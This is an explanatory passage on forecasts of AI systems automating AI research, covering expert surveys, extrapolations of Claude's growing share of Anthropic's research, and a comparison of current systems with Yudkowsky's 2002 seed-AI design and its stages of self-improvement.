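In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Grace's team also asked about the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought this argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong.

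Most forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates. In February, Kwa published a simple model in which AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development around 2032. In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's calculation from Anthropic's index that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year if nothing interferes. Some well-informed people had expected far less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

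The spread is not surprising, because there are only two published figures and they fit several different paths. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from about 1 to 26 per cent in six months. If it keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 50 per cent in February 2027 and approach 100 per cent a year later. If it instead follows an S-curve, and the odds that Claude leads a given task rise 35-fold again, it will reach 92 per cent by February 2027. The share could also level off well below 100 per cent if the remaining tasks are the ones that need judgement.

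### How these systems compare with a seed AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest in design to the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2002, because its makers built it from the start to modify and improve itself. But it can change only its tools and methods, not the language model that supplies nearly all its intelligence. In Yudkowsky's terms, most of the improver stays the same while the material changes. He expected a mind that could revise every part of itself.

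The loop inside an AI company is much more powerful and looks less like Yudkowsky's design. Claude writes most of the code with which Anthropic builds and trains the next Claude, which goes a long way towards what Yudkowsky called self-encapsulation, an AI writing its own parts. But the mind itself is still a network that neither Claude nor its makers can read like a program. Each round also takes months of training and produces a new system, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI making a stream of small edits to itself.

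His stages of development fit the systems of 2026 unevenly. These systems do enough of the work to have reached or passed the fourth stage, where the AI does the same kind of work as its programmers. But they seem nearer the third stage when judged by how far their improvements lead. At that stage, the AI always has many small improvements available but relies mostly on people to open up new kinds. He allowed for such a mismatch, but he did not expect the AI to write nearly all the code while people still decided what the code was for.

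Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, and says it has not reached this point. An AI that did this by training a new network would meet Yudkowsky's condition for a hard takeoff, since it would need no further help from its programmers, but it would still lack the readable, editable mind of his design.
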